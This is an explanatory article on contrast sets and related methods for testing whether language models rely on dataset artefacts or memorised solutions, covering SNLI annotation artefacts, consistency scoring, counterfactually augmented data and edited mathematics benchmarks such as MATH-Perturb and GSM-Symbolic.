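# Contrast sets for testing whether language models rely on benchmark artefacts

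## What contrast sets are and the shortcuts they test for

A contrast set is a small group of test items that look almost alike but have different correct answers. Researchers use them to check whether a language model answers a benchmark's questions using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure or relies on an accidental pattern in the data. One much-studied pattern is in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a 2015 collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The words "sleeping" and "cat" appear often in pairs labelled "contradiction" and almost never in pairs labelled "entailment".

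Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it leaves the matter open. The gold answer, or gold label, is the one the dataset counts as correct. It should be impossible to tell the gold label from the hypothesis alone, since "The dogs are sleeping" contradicts one premise and follows from another. In SNLI, though, a guesser who answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" will usually be right without reading the premise.

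SNLI's makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced the telltale words to workers' habits under this procedure. Saying that somebody is asleep contradicts nearly any caption about an activity, and "cat" is probably common in contradictions because many of the photographs showed dogs. Workers made neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose ("to catch a stick") and entailed ones by making the caption vaguer ("animal" for "dog"). The worked example in their instructions did both and likely primed them. Length also differed by label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

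Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, put a number on such clues with a simple ratio:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In SNLI, 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in examples labelled contradiction, as were 84% of the 49 occurrences of "cat" and all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". SNLI's three labels are roughly equally common, so the share would be about 33% for a word unrelated to the label.

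An artefact is an accidental pattern in the data that makes it possible to predict the gold answer without the ability under test. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that relies on an artefact. Every item in a dataset with artefacts may be correct. For example, "The dogs are sleeping" does contradict a caption about running dogs. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the fault lies in the distribution of the samples. Proofreading misses it because people examine examples one at a time, while a model in training picks up patterns that recur across thousands of them.

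The usual way of testing a model misses it too. Researchers randomly split a dataset into training and test parts. The test items are new to the model, but the same workers wrote them with the same habits, so "sleeping" predicts contradiction equally well in both parts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. All three also work on a random test split, so a high score there doesn't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link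 between shape and position, the network dropped to random guessing because it had learned the position.

### Partial-input baselines

Researchers commonly look for artefacts by withholding part of every item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) list the steps in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*: choose which part to keep, cut all training and test items down to it, train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training items, and test it on the cut-down test items. The model's score is the partial-input baseline. On SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, and it scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. Poliak and colleagues' neural model, also given only the hypotheses, scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most-frequent-label score on six of the ten NLI datasets they tested.

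Models can also be tested on multiple-choice options without the question, which gives a score called choices-only accuracy. The options are the gold answer and one or more distractors (wrong options), and the artefacts in them can be very plain. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and in 2025 its makers released a two-option version because test-taking tricks worked on the original. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) computed six surface features of each answer in the new version, including its length and number of negations. A classifier using only these features told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Without the negation count, it managed 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues concede that some of this is natural, because the true reply to a misconception is often a denial. That explanation doesn't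 apply to HaluEval QA, a benchmark of true and hallucinated answers, where the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

Items written by a language model can have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored 82% and 88% on hypotheses written by OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI itself.

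A low partial-input score, however, is weak evidence that a dataset is free of artefacts. Feng and colleagues modified SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. A model that sees both sentences can then score perfectly without understanding either, but the code words don't help a model that sees only one. They found a milder version of this problem in the real dataset. When they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously missed. In one of these items, the extra word was "camera", which would not help a human reader judge the hypothesis that a young boy is crying.

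### Whether a model takes the shortcut

A high partial-input score is evidence that a model could do well on the dataset by using a shortcut. Whether a given model does so when it sees the full item is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the hypothesis-only classifier and the model that reads both sentences are different models with different training, so the score of the first does not reveal how the second reaches its answers. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person who learns a task from examples full of artefacts. The person has to rely on the artefacts if the teacher hides the premises, but may still learn to do the task properly if the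 premises are shown.

To test whether models relied on artefacts in the dataset, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. They ran three strong NLI models of the time on both. The best scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if the relations between the sentences were subtler in the hard items. A model that ignored the premise could hardly reach 72.7% on items where the hypothesis alone suggests the wrong label, so these models must have been using the premise much of the time.

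Cleaner evidence comes from an item in which the artefact stays where it was and the gold answer changes.

### Definition and scoring

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, gave this idea a formal definition. Take a test item x, the pivot, with gold answer y. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between two items and ε a small bound. Around the pivot lies the set

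{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

which contains every item x′ closer to the pivot than ε, together with its gold answer y′. Gardner and colleagues call this the local decision boundary; it works like a map of which answer is right in the pivot's neighbourhood. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from it, and the people who build one usually choose items with y′ ≠ y.

The definition doesn't specify how to measure d for sentences or how to draw the sample. Gardner and colleagues left both to the judgement of experts on the task, who make small edits that change the correct answer. The edits have to be small to preserve most of the wording, and with it most of any artefact.

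A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every item correctly. Contrast consistency is the share of sets that the model passes. An invented pair, in which the editor changes the premise but keeps the hypothesis, illustrates how consistency differs from accuracy.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold answer | Answer of a model that ignores the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | Two dogs are running through a field. | The dogs are sleeping. | contradiction | contradiction |
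| Edited item | Two dogs are dozing in a field. | The dogs are sleeping. | entailment | contradiction |

The model gets one item in each pair right and the other wrong. Over 100 such pairs, it answers 100 of 200 items correctly (50% accuracy) but passes none of the pairs (0% consistency). A model that guessed at random between the two labels would have about the same accuracy but would pass about 25 pairs. Consistency can therefore distinguish random guessing from a fixed rule that ignores the edit, even when their accuracy is the same.

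When sets contain two items, a model with accuracy a can have a consistency anywhere from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to a. A model with 80% accuracy may therefore pass between 60% and 80% of the pairs, depending on whether its mistakes fall in the same pairs or different ones. Larger sets can widen this gap. If a set holds one true statement and three false ones, a model that always answers "false" gets 75% of the items right but fails the set.

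Whether a contrast set exposes a shortcut depends on which part of the item the editor changes. Suppose the editor had kept the running dogs and changed the hypothesis to "The animals are outdoors". The gold answer would again move from contradiction to entailment, but "animals" and "outdoors" are typical of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, so a model that reads only the hypothesis could get both items right. A contrast set can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer somewhere in the set. The set also includes only a sample of the possible edits, so a model that passes it may still fail on others. Gardner and colleagues therefore claim only negative predictive power for the method, meaning that failing a contrast set shows that a model's rule is wrong near the pivot, but passing does not show that the rule is right.

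### Relatives and ancestors

Adversarial examples also use small edits, but the editor looks for a change that alters the model's prediction while the correct answer stays the same, such as a misspelling that switches the prediction from "entailment" to "neutral". They reveal sensitivity to irrelevant changes, while contrast sets reveal failures to respond to relevant ones. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing a contrast set, because the set would then be skewed towards that model's weaknesses.

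The idea is much older than language models. Linguists use minimal pairs, two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, to show that a language treats the two sounds as distinct; "pat" and "bat" do this for English p and b. Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed as a challenge for machines in 2011, do something similar with pronouns. In an example from a dataset of this type used by Poliak and colleagues, "they" means the dogs in "People raise dogs because they are obedient" but the people in "People raise dogs because they are afraid of thieves". The NLI version of the dataset replaces the pronoun with one of the two candidates, and the task is to judge whether the result follows. The hypothesis-only model scored 49.95% on it, the same as always naming the most frequent label. Gardner and colleagues added to this tradition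 by grouping edited items around an existing test item and scoring each group jointly.

### Construction routes and the new answer

People can write the edits by hand, as experts did for the ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues covered. Rules can also generate them, for instance by replacing one name with another where a program can work out the consequence. A language model can write them too. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses one model to propose suspect patterns and another to produce the edits. Researchers can also recombine existing items, as Elazar and colleagues did when they paired a hypothesis with the premise of another item drawn at random.

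Whatever method researchers use, they need to ensure that the edited item really has its new answer. A human writer can judge this, though it takes time and the writer will make some mistakes. It is harder for a program, because, as Gardner and colleagues observe, a rule for moving items across the decision boundary would usually require a model that can already do the task. New text needs its labels checked whether a person or a program writes it. Namjoo and colleagues cite avoiding this check as an advantage of their own remedy for TruthfulQA, which was to delete pairs until the surface features barely predicted the answer. Random re-pairing assumes that the two sentences it puts together have no relation to each other, and Elazar and colleagues had to check samples by hand to see how often that holds.

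Even when the label is certain to be correct, the edit itself can become an artefact. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require two passages, the first of which leads to a name and the second of which gives a fact about it. If a program changes the name only in the second passage, the chain breaks and the passages no longer support an answer. The 11 systems they evaluated had to rank the intact version above the broken one. On 2,214 pairs, their success rates ranged from 73.2% to 99.8%, with ties counting half. A scorer that used only the probability a language model assigned to each passage separately, without following the chain, reached 99.7% because the out-of-place name was enough to distinguish the two versions. Han and colleagues, who call this analysis exploratory, therefore add a control version in which the name changes in both passages, so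 that the edit is present but the chain still holds. The control is an imperfect match because it contains two edited passages, while the broken version contains only one.

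## Expert-written contrast sets for ten language datasets

Gardner and 25 colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets to see whether the method would work on very different tasks. Five of the datasets test reading comprehension. The other five cover film reviews, the order of events in news reports, arguments for and against a claim, sentences about pairs of photographs, and grammatical parsing.

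The editors were researchers who knew the task well, and most were editing a dataset they had built themselves. Gardner and colleagues preferred them to crowd workers because a dataset's makers know best which abilities it should test, and that knowledge is hard to convey in instructions. In their procedure, the editors list the phenomena the dataset is about, then draw pivots from the test set and edit each one using the list, without adding new kinds of difficulty. Ideally, they do this before the dataset is released, but all ten of these sets were made afterwards, when the editors could already have known how published models failed.

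The editors worked without a model to avoid skewing the sets towards one model's weaknesses. The makers of two of the datasets, DROP and Quoref, had originally used a model to filter out questions it could already answer. Gardner and colleagues allow editors to try a model on a handful of early edits to learn which phenomena are worth the time, provided that they stop using it before the real editing starts. The weaknesses of 2020 models may therefore still have influenced the choice of phenomena, if not the wording of the items.

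### Editing DROP questions and parsed sentences

DROP contains questions about numbers and events in Wikipedia paragraphs on American football games, census results and wars. It has several known artefacts. The most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order in which the paragraph mentions them. Many questions also need only one step of reasoning.

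The editors made three kinds of change:

- They added reasoning steps. Football questions often required several, such as finding two touchdowns and subtracting their lengths, but questions on census results and wars rarely did. The editors borrowed patterns from the training data to lengthen them.
- They inverted the meaning of part of the question, for instance by replacing "shortest" with "longest", or by asking which countries did something instead of how many.
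- They reordered events, by swapping them in the question, swapping them in the passage, or exchanging their dates.

Exchanging the dates directly counters one of the artefacts. A model that always names the event the paragraph mentions first gets the original question right, but after the exchange it gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the edited questions by type and scored a DROP model of the time on each group. The measure was F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the gold answer. The model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on inverted ones and 47.3 on reordered ones, compared with 79.9 on the original test set. Added steps make a question harder for anybody, so the drop to 67.5 needn't involve a shortcut at all. Reordering adds little difficulty, and the low score there fits a model that relied on the order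 of the paragraph, although the group had only 25 questions. (Language models have since written edits of these kinds for DROP as well.)

Parsing needed a different approach. A parser works out which word each other word in a sentence depends on, and phrases that begin with a preposition are a classic difficulty. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the last two words describe the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. The editors searched four treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammar marked up, for phrases that could attach to either a verb or a noun. They then changed a noun phrase next to the preposition so that the meaning required the other attachment, and marked up the new sentence. This is one of the pairs:

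| | Sentence | Word that the "with" phrase belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Original | They demanded talks with local US commanders. | talks |
| Edited | They demanded talks with great urgency. | demanded |

Both sentences contain the words "demanded talks with", so a parser that decides from those three words alone must get one sentence wrong. The attachment changes from noun to verb in half of the 150 pairs and from verb to noun in the other half.

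Some edits leave the gold answer unchanged. In MATRES, a dataset about the order of events, one edit reorders "followed a normal progression once she was picked" so that the picking is mentioned first, but the events still happened in the same order. A model that infers the order of events from word order would fail on such an item, but so might one that handles unusual sentences poorly.

### Results with models from 2020

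For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues took a model that was at or near the best at the time, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on original and edited items. The table gives four of the ten results. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP. For DROP, the first two scores are F1, and a set counts as passed if every answer in it has an F1 above 0.8.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
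|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about numbers and events in a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| English parsing | Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets. The smallest decline was 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM, where the model judges whether an argument supports a claim, and the largest was 25.7 points on DROP. The parser's 17.3% looks startling because it had scored 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard parsing benchmark. The score is low partly because the editors picked difficult sentences. Even before editing, the parser got only 64.7% of these attachments right, compared with about 79% for prepositions in general.

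These scores come from 2020 models and are of little use for judging current ones. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, repeated the test with Flan-T5-11B, a language model whose training had included data from all these datasets. Its consistency was much higher than the 2020 figures on IMDb, Quoref and two other datasets, but it was high in absolute terms only on IMDb. On DROP and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, consistency did not improve as much as scores on ordinary items. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning before answering did not raise consistency on any dataset. Gupta and colleagues also trained a range of smaller models for single tasks. The best sentiment model reached 95.7% on the edited IMDb reviews, so the drop that BERT had shown there in 2020 was almost gone by 2023.

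### Were the edited items harder for people?

Models might do worse on edited items because the items are harder, or because some of their gold answers are wrong. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items from each of four datasets, along with one edited version of each item. Nobody answered items from a dataset they had edited.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Drop for people | Drop for the model |
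|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

The human check is convincing on IMDb, where people did about equally well on both versions. It is less clear on Quoref, whose questions depend on working out whom a pronoun or description refers to. The editors sometimes inserted sentences between the two mentions or asked about "the father of the person" instead of the person, which gives a reader more to keep track of. People scored 6.8 points lower on the edited questions. If the edits made the questions harder for the model by the same amount, they would account for 45% of its 15.1-point drop. Gardner and colleagues describe human performance as comparable across the two versions, which is generous for Quoref.

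The check also left out six datasets, including DROP and MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time. Model scores fell most on these two, by 25.7 and 24.0 points, and nobody measured how much human scores would have fallen.

### Reading consistency against accuracy

Consistency is never higher than accuracy, so a low consistency score is hard to interpret by itself. A useful comparison is the consistency expected if a model's mistakes on original and edited items were unrelated. For sets of two items, this is the product of the two accuracies, which for IMDb is 0.938 × 0.842, or about 79%. Five of the ten datasets have exactly one edited item per set and can be compared in this way. The products below come from multiplying the published scores; Gardner and colleagues do not calculate them.

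| Dataset | Product of the two accuracies | Observed consistency |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| ROPES | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| English parsing | 29.8 | 17.3 |

Parsing stands out because its consistency is well below the product of the two accuracies. This suggests that the parser tends to give the same answer to both items in a pair, since each success on one then comes with a failure on the other. Counts recovered from the published percentages show that, out of 150 pairs, the parser got 97 originals and 69 edited sentences right. It got both right in 26 pairs, exactly one in 114, and neither in 10. If it chose only between the noun and the verb, it kept the same attachment in the 114 pairs where it got exactly one right. That is 76% of the pairs, compared with about 51% if its mistakes on the two sentences were unrelated. Gardner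 and colleagues conclude that the parser can almost never change its attachment in response to the phrase. The counts support a milder claim, since the parser changed its attachment in 36 pairs and was right both times in 26 of them.

A model may still rely on shortcuts when its consistency is close to the product of its accuracies on the original and contrast examples, as on IMDb. Some original examples are harder than others, so mistakes tend to fall in the same pairs, which raises consistency. Giving both examples in a pair the same answer lowers it, because their correct labels differ, and the two effects can cancel out.

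Consistency also depends on the number of items in each set. NLVR2 has about two edited items for each original, and the model's consistency was 30.1%. If its errors were independent, the expected consistency would be 0.764 × 0.611, or 47%, for an original and one edited item, and 0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611, or about 29%, for an original and two. The model was slightly above the second figure. Comparing consistency across datasets without allowing for set size would make this model look much less responsive to the edits than it was.

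Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, developed a more careful version of this comparison. Suppose a model gives a correct answers over n pairs. The number of ways to arrange these answers so that the model passes exactly c pairs is

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor chooses the pairs that the model passes, the second chooses the pairs with one correct answer, and the third settles which of the two items is the correct one. Altogether there are C(2n, a) arrangements. Relative consistency is the share of them in which the model passes no more pairs than it really did. With two pairs and two correct answers, for example, there are six arrangements: two put both correct answers in the same pair and four split them. A model that passes no pair has a relative consistency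 of 4/6, or 67%, and a model that passes one has 100%.

By this measure the parser scores close to 0% and the ROPES model 97.8%, though their ordinary consistencies are nearly the same (17.3% and 17.6%). The ROPES model, which answers questions by applying a background passage to a new situation, was wrong most of the time, but its correct answers fell in the same pairs more often than chance would predict. Johnson and Marasović point out that the formula treats all items as equally difficult, though real items vary in difficulty.

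An evaluation that reports only accuracy shows none of this. Two later benchmark suites reused the IMDb and BoolQ contrast sets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) kept only the edits that change the answer. Its robustness score is a model's worst result across the versions of an item, which is close to consistency. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), designed for the European Union's AI Act, reports plain accuracy.

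### Time and cost

For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, or up to 250 hours for 1,000, and the one editor stopped after 150 edits. Few sentences could be altered in the right way. Phrases with "of", for instance, always attach to a noun, so the editor could not use them. To alter a suitable sentence, the editor had to find a noun phrase that sounded natural and then redo part of the grammatical mark-up.

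The times reported for individual datasets include checking and are sometimes higher than the general estimate. Three people spent about 70 hours on 588 IMDb reviews, or about seven minutes per review. ROPES took about four minutes per item and DROP took one. Most of the differences seem to come from the length of the text and how much of it has to change. Reversing the sentiment of a film review means altering it in many places, while a DROP edit may replace one word.

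The sets are small because writing them takes experts' time. BoolQ has 339 edited questions, but they are based on only 70 originals, so passing or failing one set changes a model's consistency by 1.4 points. Gardner and colleagues argue that a test set only has to be big enough to support conclusions about a model, and that a week of one person's time is small compared with the effort of building a dataset. Their argument about size is reasonable for an overall score, but harder to accept for comparisons between types of edit, where the groups can be as small as DROP's 25 reordered questions.

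### What human editors tend to change

A contrast set tests only the phenomena that experts choose to cover. The parsing set covers one kind of ambiguity, so it does not test how the parser handles others, such as the scope of an adjective. BoolQ's questions came from people's Google searches, so the editors had no list of intended phenomena to start from and had to use their own sense of what mattered.

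People also have habits in how they edit. The best evidence comes from a related project that used crowd workers as editors and aimed mainly to improve training. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers $0.65 an edit to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes. Others changed either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to produce each of the two other labels. Training data extended with such edits is called counterfactually augmented.

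Gardner and colleagues used the same IMDb test reviews and BERT set-up to compare expert editors with crowd workers. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits. On the experts' edits of the same 488 reviews, it fell about twice as far, from 93.8% to 84.2%. Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because people's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on the experts' versions. The experts probably made less predictable edits.

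The crowd workers' edits were predictable. To make a review positive, they most often removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and inserted "great", "good" and "best". Kaushik and colleagues trained a simple classifier that weighs individual words and ignores their order. It scored 80.0% when trained and tested on original reviews and 91.2% when trained and tested on edited ones, so the edited reviews were easier to classify from their vocabulary. When trained on edited reviews and tested on originals, it scored only 58.3%. BERT also learned to tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Editing had thus replaced one set of artefacts with another, and a model could learn the editors' habits from edited training data. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues provide no matching training data with their contrast sets.

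In the SNLI data, the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier depended heavily on which sentence workers had edited. Kaushik and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. It scored 15.4% when workers had changed the premise and 53.2% when they had changed the hypothesis. The 15.4% is almost exactly what the design implies. Each hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each of the other two labels. If the classifier was right about the original pair, it is wrong about both new ones, and if it was wrong, it gets one of the two right. Its expected score is therefore (100 − 69)/2, or 15.5%. Editing the hypothesis gave workers a chance to write new clues to the label, and the classifier stayed well above the 34.6% it would have scored by always choosing the most frequent label.

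Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the workers' SNLI edits by type. They counted 2,760 examples with a short phrase replaced, 1,568 with single words replaced and 1,462 with something inserted. Only 344 changed a number or quantity, and 200 changed a negation. In one example from the paper, the editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make a hypothesis false. A model trained on many edits of this kind and few that change numbers can learn to compare verbs and ignore everything else, and then miss the change from "two children" to "three children".

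Joshi and He trained a model on 700 SNLI pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on changes of negation. A model trained on the same amount of unedited SNLI data scored 69.3% on those negation items, so training on insertions had lowered accuracy on negation. Joshi and He also proved that augmentation can increase the error of a simplified linear model. Under their assumptions, this happens whenever the edited features account for less than about 77% of the legitimate signal.

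The edits even strengthened an artefact already present in SNLI, where hypotheses with words like "not" are mostly contradictions. On items where such a hypothesis was not a contradiction, models trained on the edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary SNLI.

All of this evidence concerns training. A narrow range of edits does less damage in a test, because the model does not learn from it, but it leaves most ways of failing unexamined. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage in training on edited pairs over the same amount of ordinary data, but still recommended expert edits for evaluation. Nobody has sorted the edits in all ten expert-written sets by type, so it is uncertain how far the experts avoided the crowd workers' habits. In MATRES, where the editors kept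 a record, 49% of the edits changed the order in which events appear in the text, 31% changed a tense and 24% changed a word like "before" (some did more than one).

### Why passing certifies nothing

A contrast set covers only some of the possible edits, so Gardner and colleagues describe a model's result on it as an upper bound on how well the model's decisions match the correct ones near the pivot. Adding another edit can make a model fail a set it had passed, but it can't reverse a failure. The BERT model's 77.8% on IMDb came from one edit per review, and adding four more could only have lowered the score or left it unchanged. Gardner and colleagues add that ordinary test sets have the same limitation, since they also leave some inputs untested.

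The word-counting classifier of Kaushik and colleagues shows that a model could score well on edited reviews while ignoring word order. After training on original and edited reviews together, it scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the edited ones, even though it could not tell "not good, just bad" from "not bad, just good". It did well because the crowdworkers' edits rarely depended on such differences.

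Gardner and colleagues read their results as a sign that models have overfitted to artefacts. The parser's paired answers support this interpretation. The MC-TACO results, however, would also fit a model that had learned very little about time and relied on no particular shortcut. The model got 38.0% of the original items and 14.0% of the edited ones right, and its consistency of 8.0% is higher than the product of the two.

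## Edited mathematics problems and the recall of known solutions

A mathematics benchmark without telltale words can still allow a shortcut, because its problems may have been in the model's training data. Two popular benchmarks, MATH (American school competition problems) and GSM8K (about 8,500 grade-school word problems), have been public since 2021, along with their worked solutions. A model trained on a problem may recall its answer, or it may recall only the method and apply it to any problem that looks similar.

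*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that a model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer after a small edit changes the problem's meaning. Recall of a method is harder to detect, because the method still works when only the numbers change.

| Edit | Does the answer change? | Does the old method work? | Shortcut that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
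| New names | No | Yes | Matching the exact wording |
| New numbers | Nearly always | Yes | Recalling the answer |
| New conditions | Yes | No | Recalling the answer or the method |
| Added irrelevant clause | No | Yes | Using every number in the text |

### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two versions of each. The first, usually with new numbers, can still be solved by the original method, while the second includes a small change that makes that method fail. Both had to stay close to the original wording and have a new answer. A second student checked every answer, and the team re-examined each problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini gave a different answer from the key.

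In one of the original problems, three of the ten people at a round table are picked at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three. Ten of them are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the edited version, the three give their presentations in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the three must still sit in a row, but now with the second presenter in the middle. That is true of a third of their possible orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. A solver who reuses the old method stops at 1/12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

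Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives six of them, with scores as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original | Edited, old method works | Edited, old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
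| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

When the original solution method still worked on the edited problems, 12 of the 18 models lost less than 4 points, if any. When the edits made that method fail, every model scored between 5.4 and 31.5 points lower than on the original problems.

### Recall or added difficulty

The large drops don't establish that models are recalling known solutions, because the method-breaking versions are harder by design. The instructions called for problems that need more advanced skills, and typical edits raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for brute force. A model that had never seen MATH would also score lower on these versions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this set is more difficult, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the edits add complexity. Gardner and colleagues used human scores on both versions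 to address the same problem for some of their datasets, but there are no such scores for this set.

Huang and colleagues looked for signs of recall by counting wrong answers to the edited problems that matched the answer to the original problem. These made up 14% to 16% of the errors of o1-mini and two Gemini models, and less than 10% of the errors of each of the other 15 models. A model repeated its response to the original problem word for word only once.

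They also read 20 errors by hand and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors, and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, came from ignoring the changed condition or reusing the old technique. If the 40% held for all 60 of o1-mini's errors, recall would account for 24 problems, or about 8.6 of the 15.8 points it lost. But with a sample of 20, the true share could be from about 22% to 61%. Recall is also hard to distinguish from ordinary misreading, since a person who had never seen the round-table problem might also overlook the order of the presenters.

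In another test, the prompt included the original problem and its solution. This helped nearly all the models when the old method still worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, for example, rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. When the method no longer worked, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously missed and missed 24 it had previously solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading example. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because o1-mini's answers vary between attempts. The original problem was a slightly better example than a random one from the same subject (78.5% compared with 76.0%).

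Huang and colleagues edited problems from both the training and test parts of MATH. MetaMath 13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. On the edits that kept the solution method, it scored 7.3% and 7.8% respectively. The new numbers removed its advantage on the training problems without making the method harder, which is strong evidence of recall in this model. Llama 3.1 8B shows a weaker version of the pattern. Its score fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on training problems and rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on test problems.

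o1-mini doesn't show this pattern. On the method-breaking edits, it lost 14.6 points on training problems and 17.4 on test problems. If it had been recalling training solutions, it should have lost more on the training problems. This isn't decisive, because the test problems are also public and require many of the same methods.

### Templates that generate thousands of versions

Huang and colleagues edited each problem by hand to make two versions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In a template, the names and numbers are variables with permitted ranges, subject to conditions such as the answer being a whole number. For example, one question gives the total number of toys and the numbers of building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and asks how many bouncy balls make up the rest.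 A program draws new values and subtracts to find the new answer.

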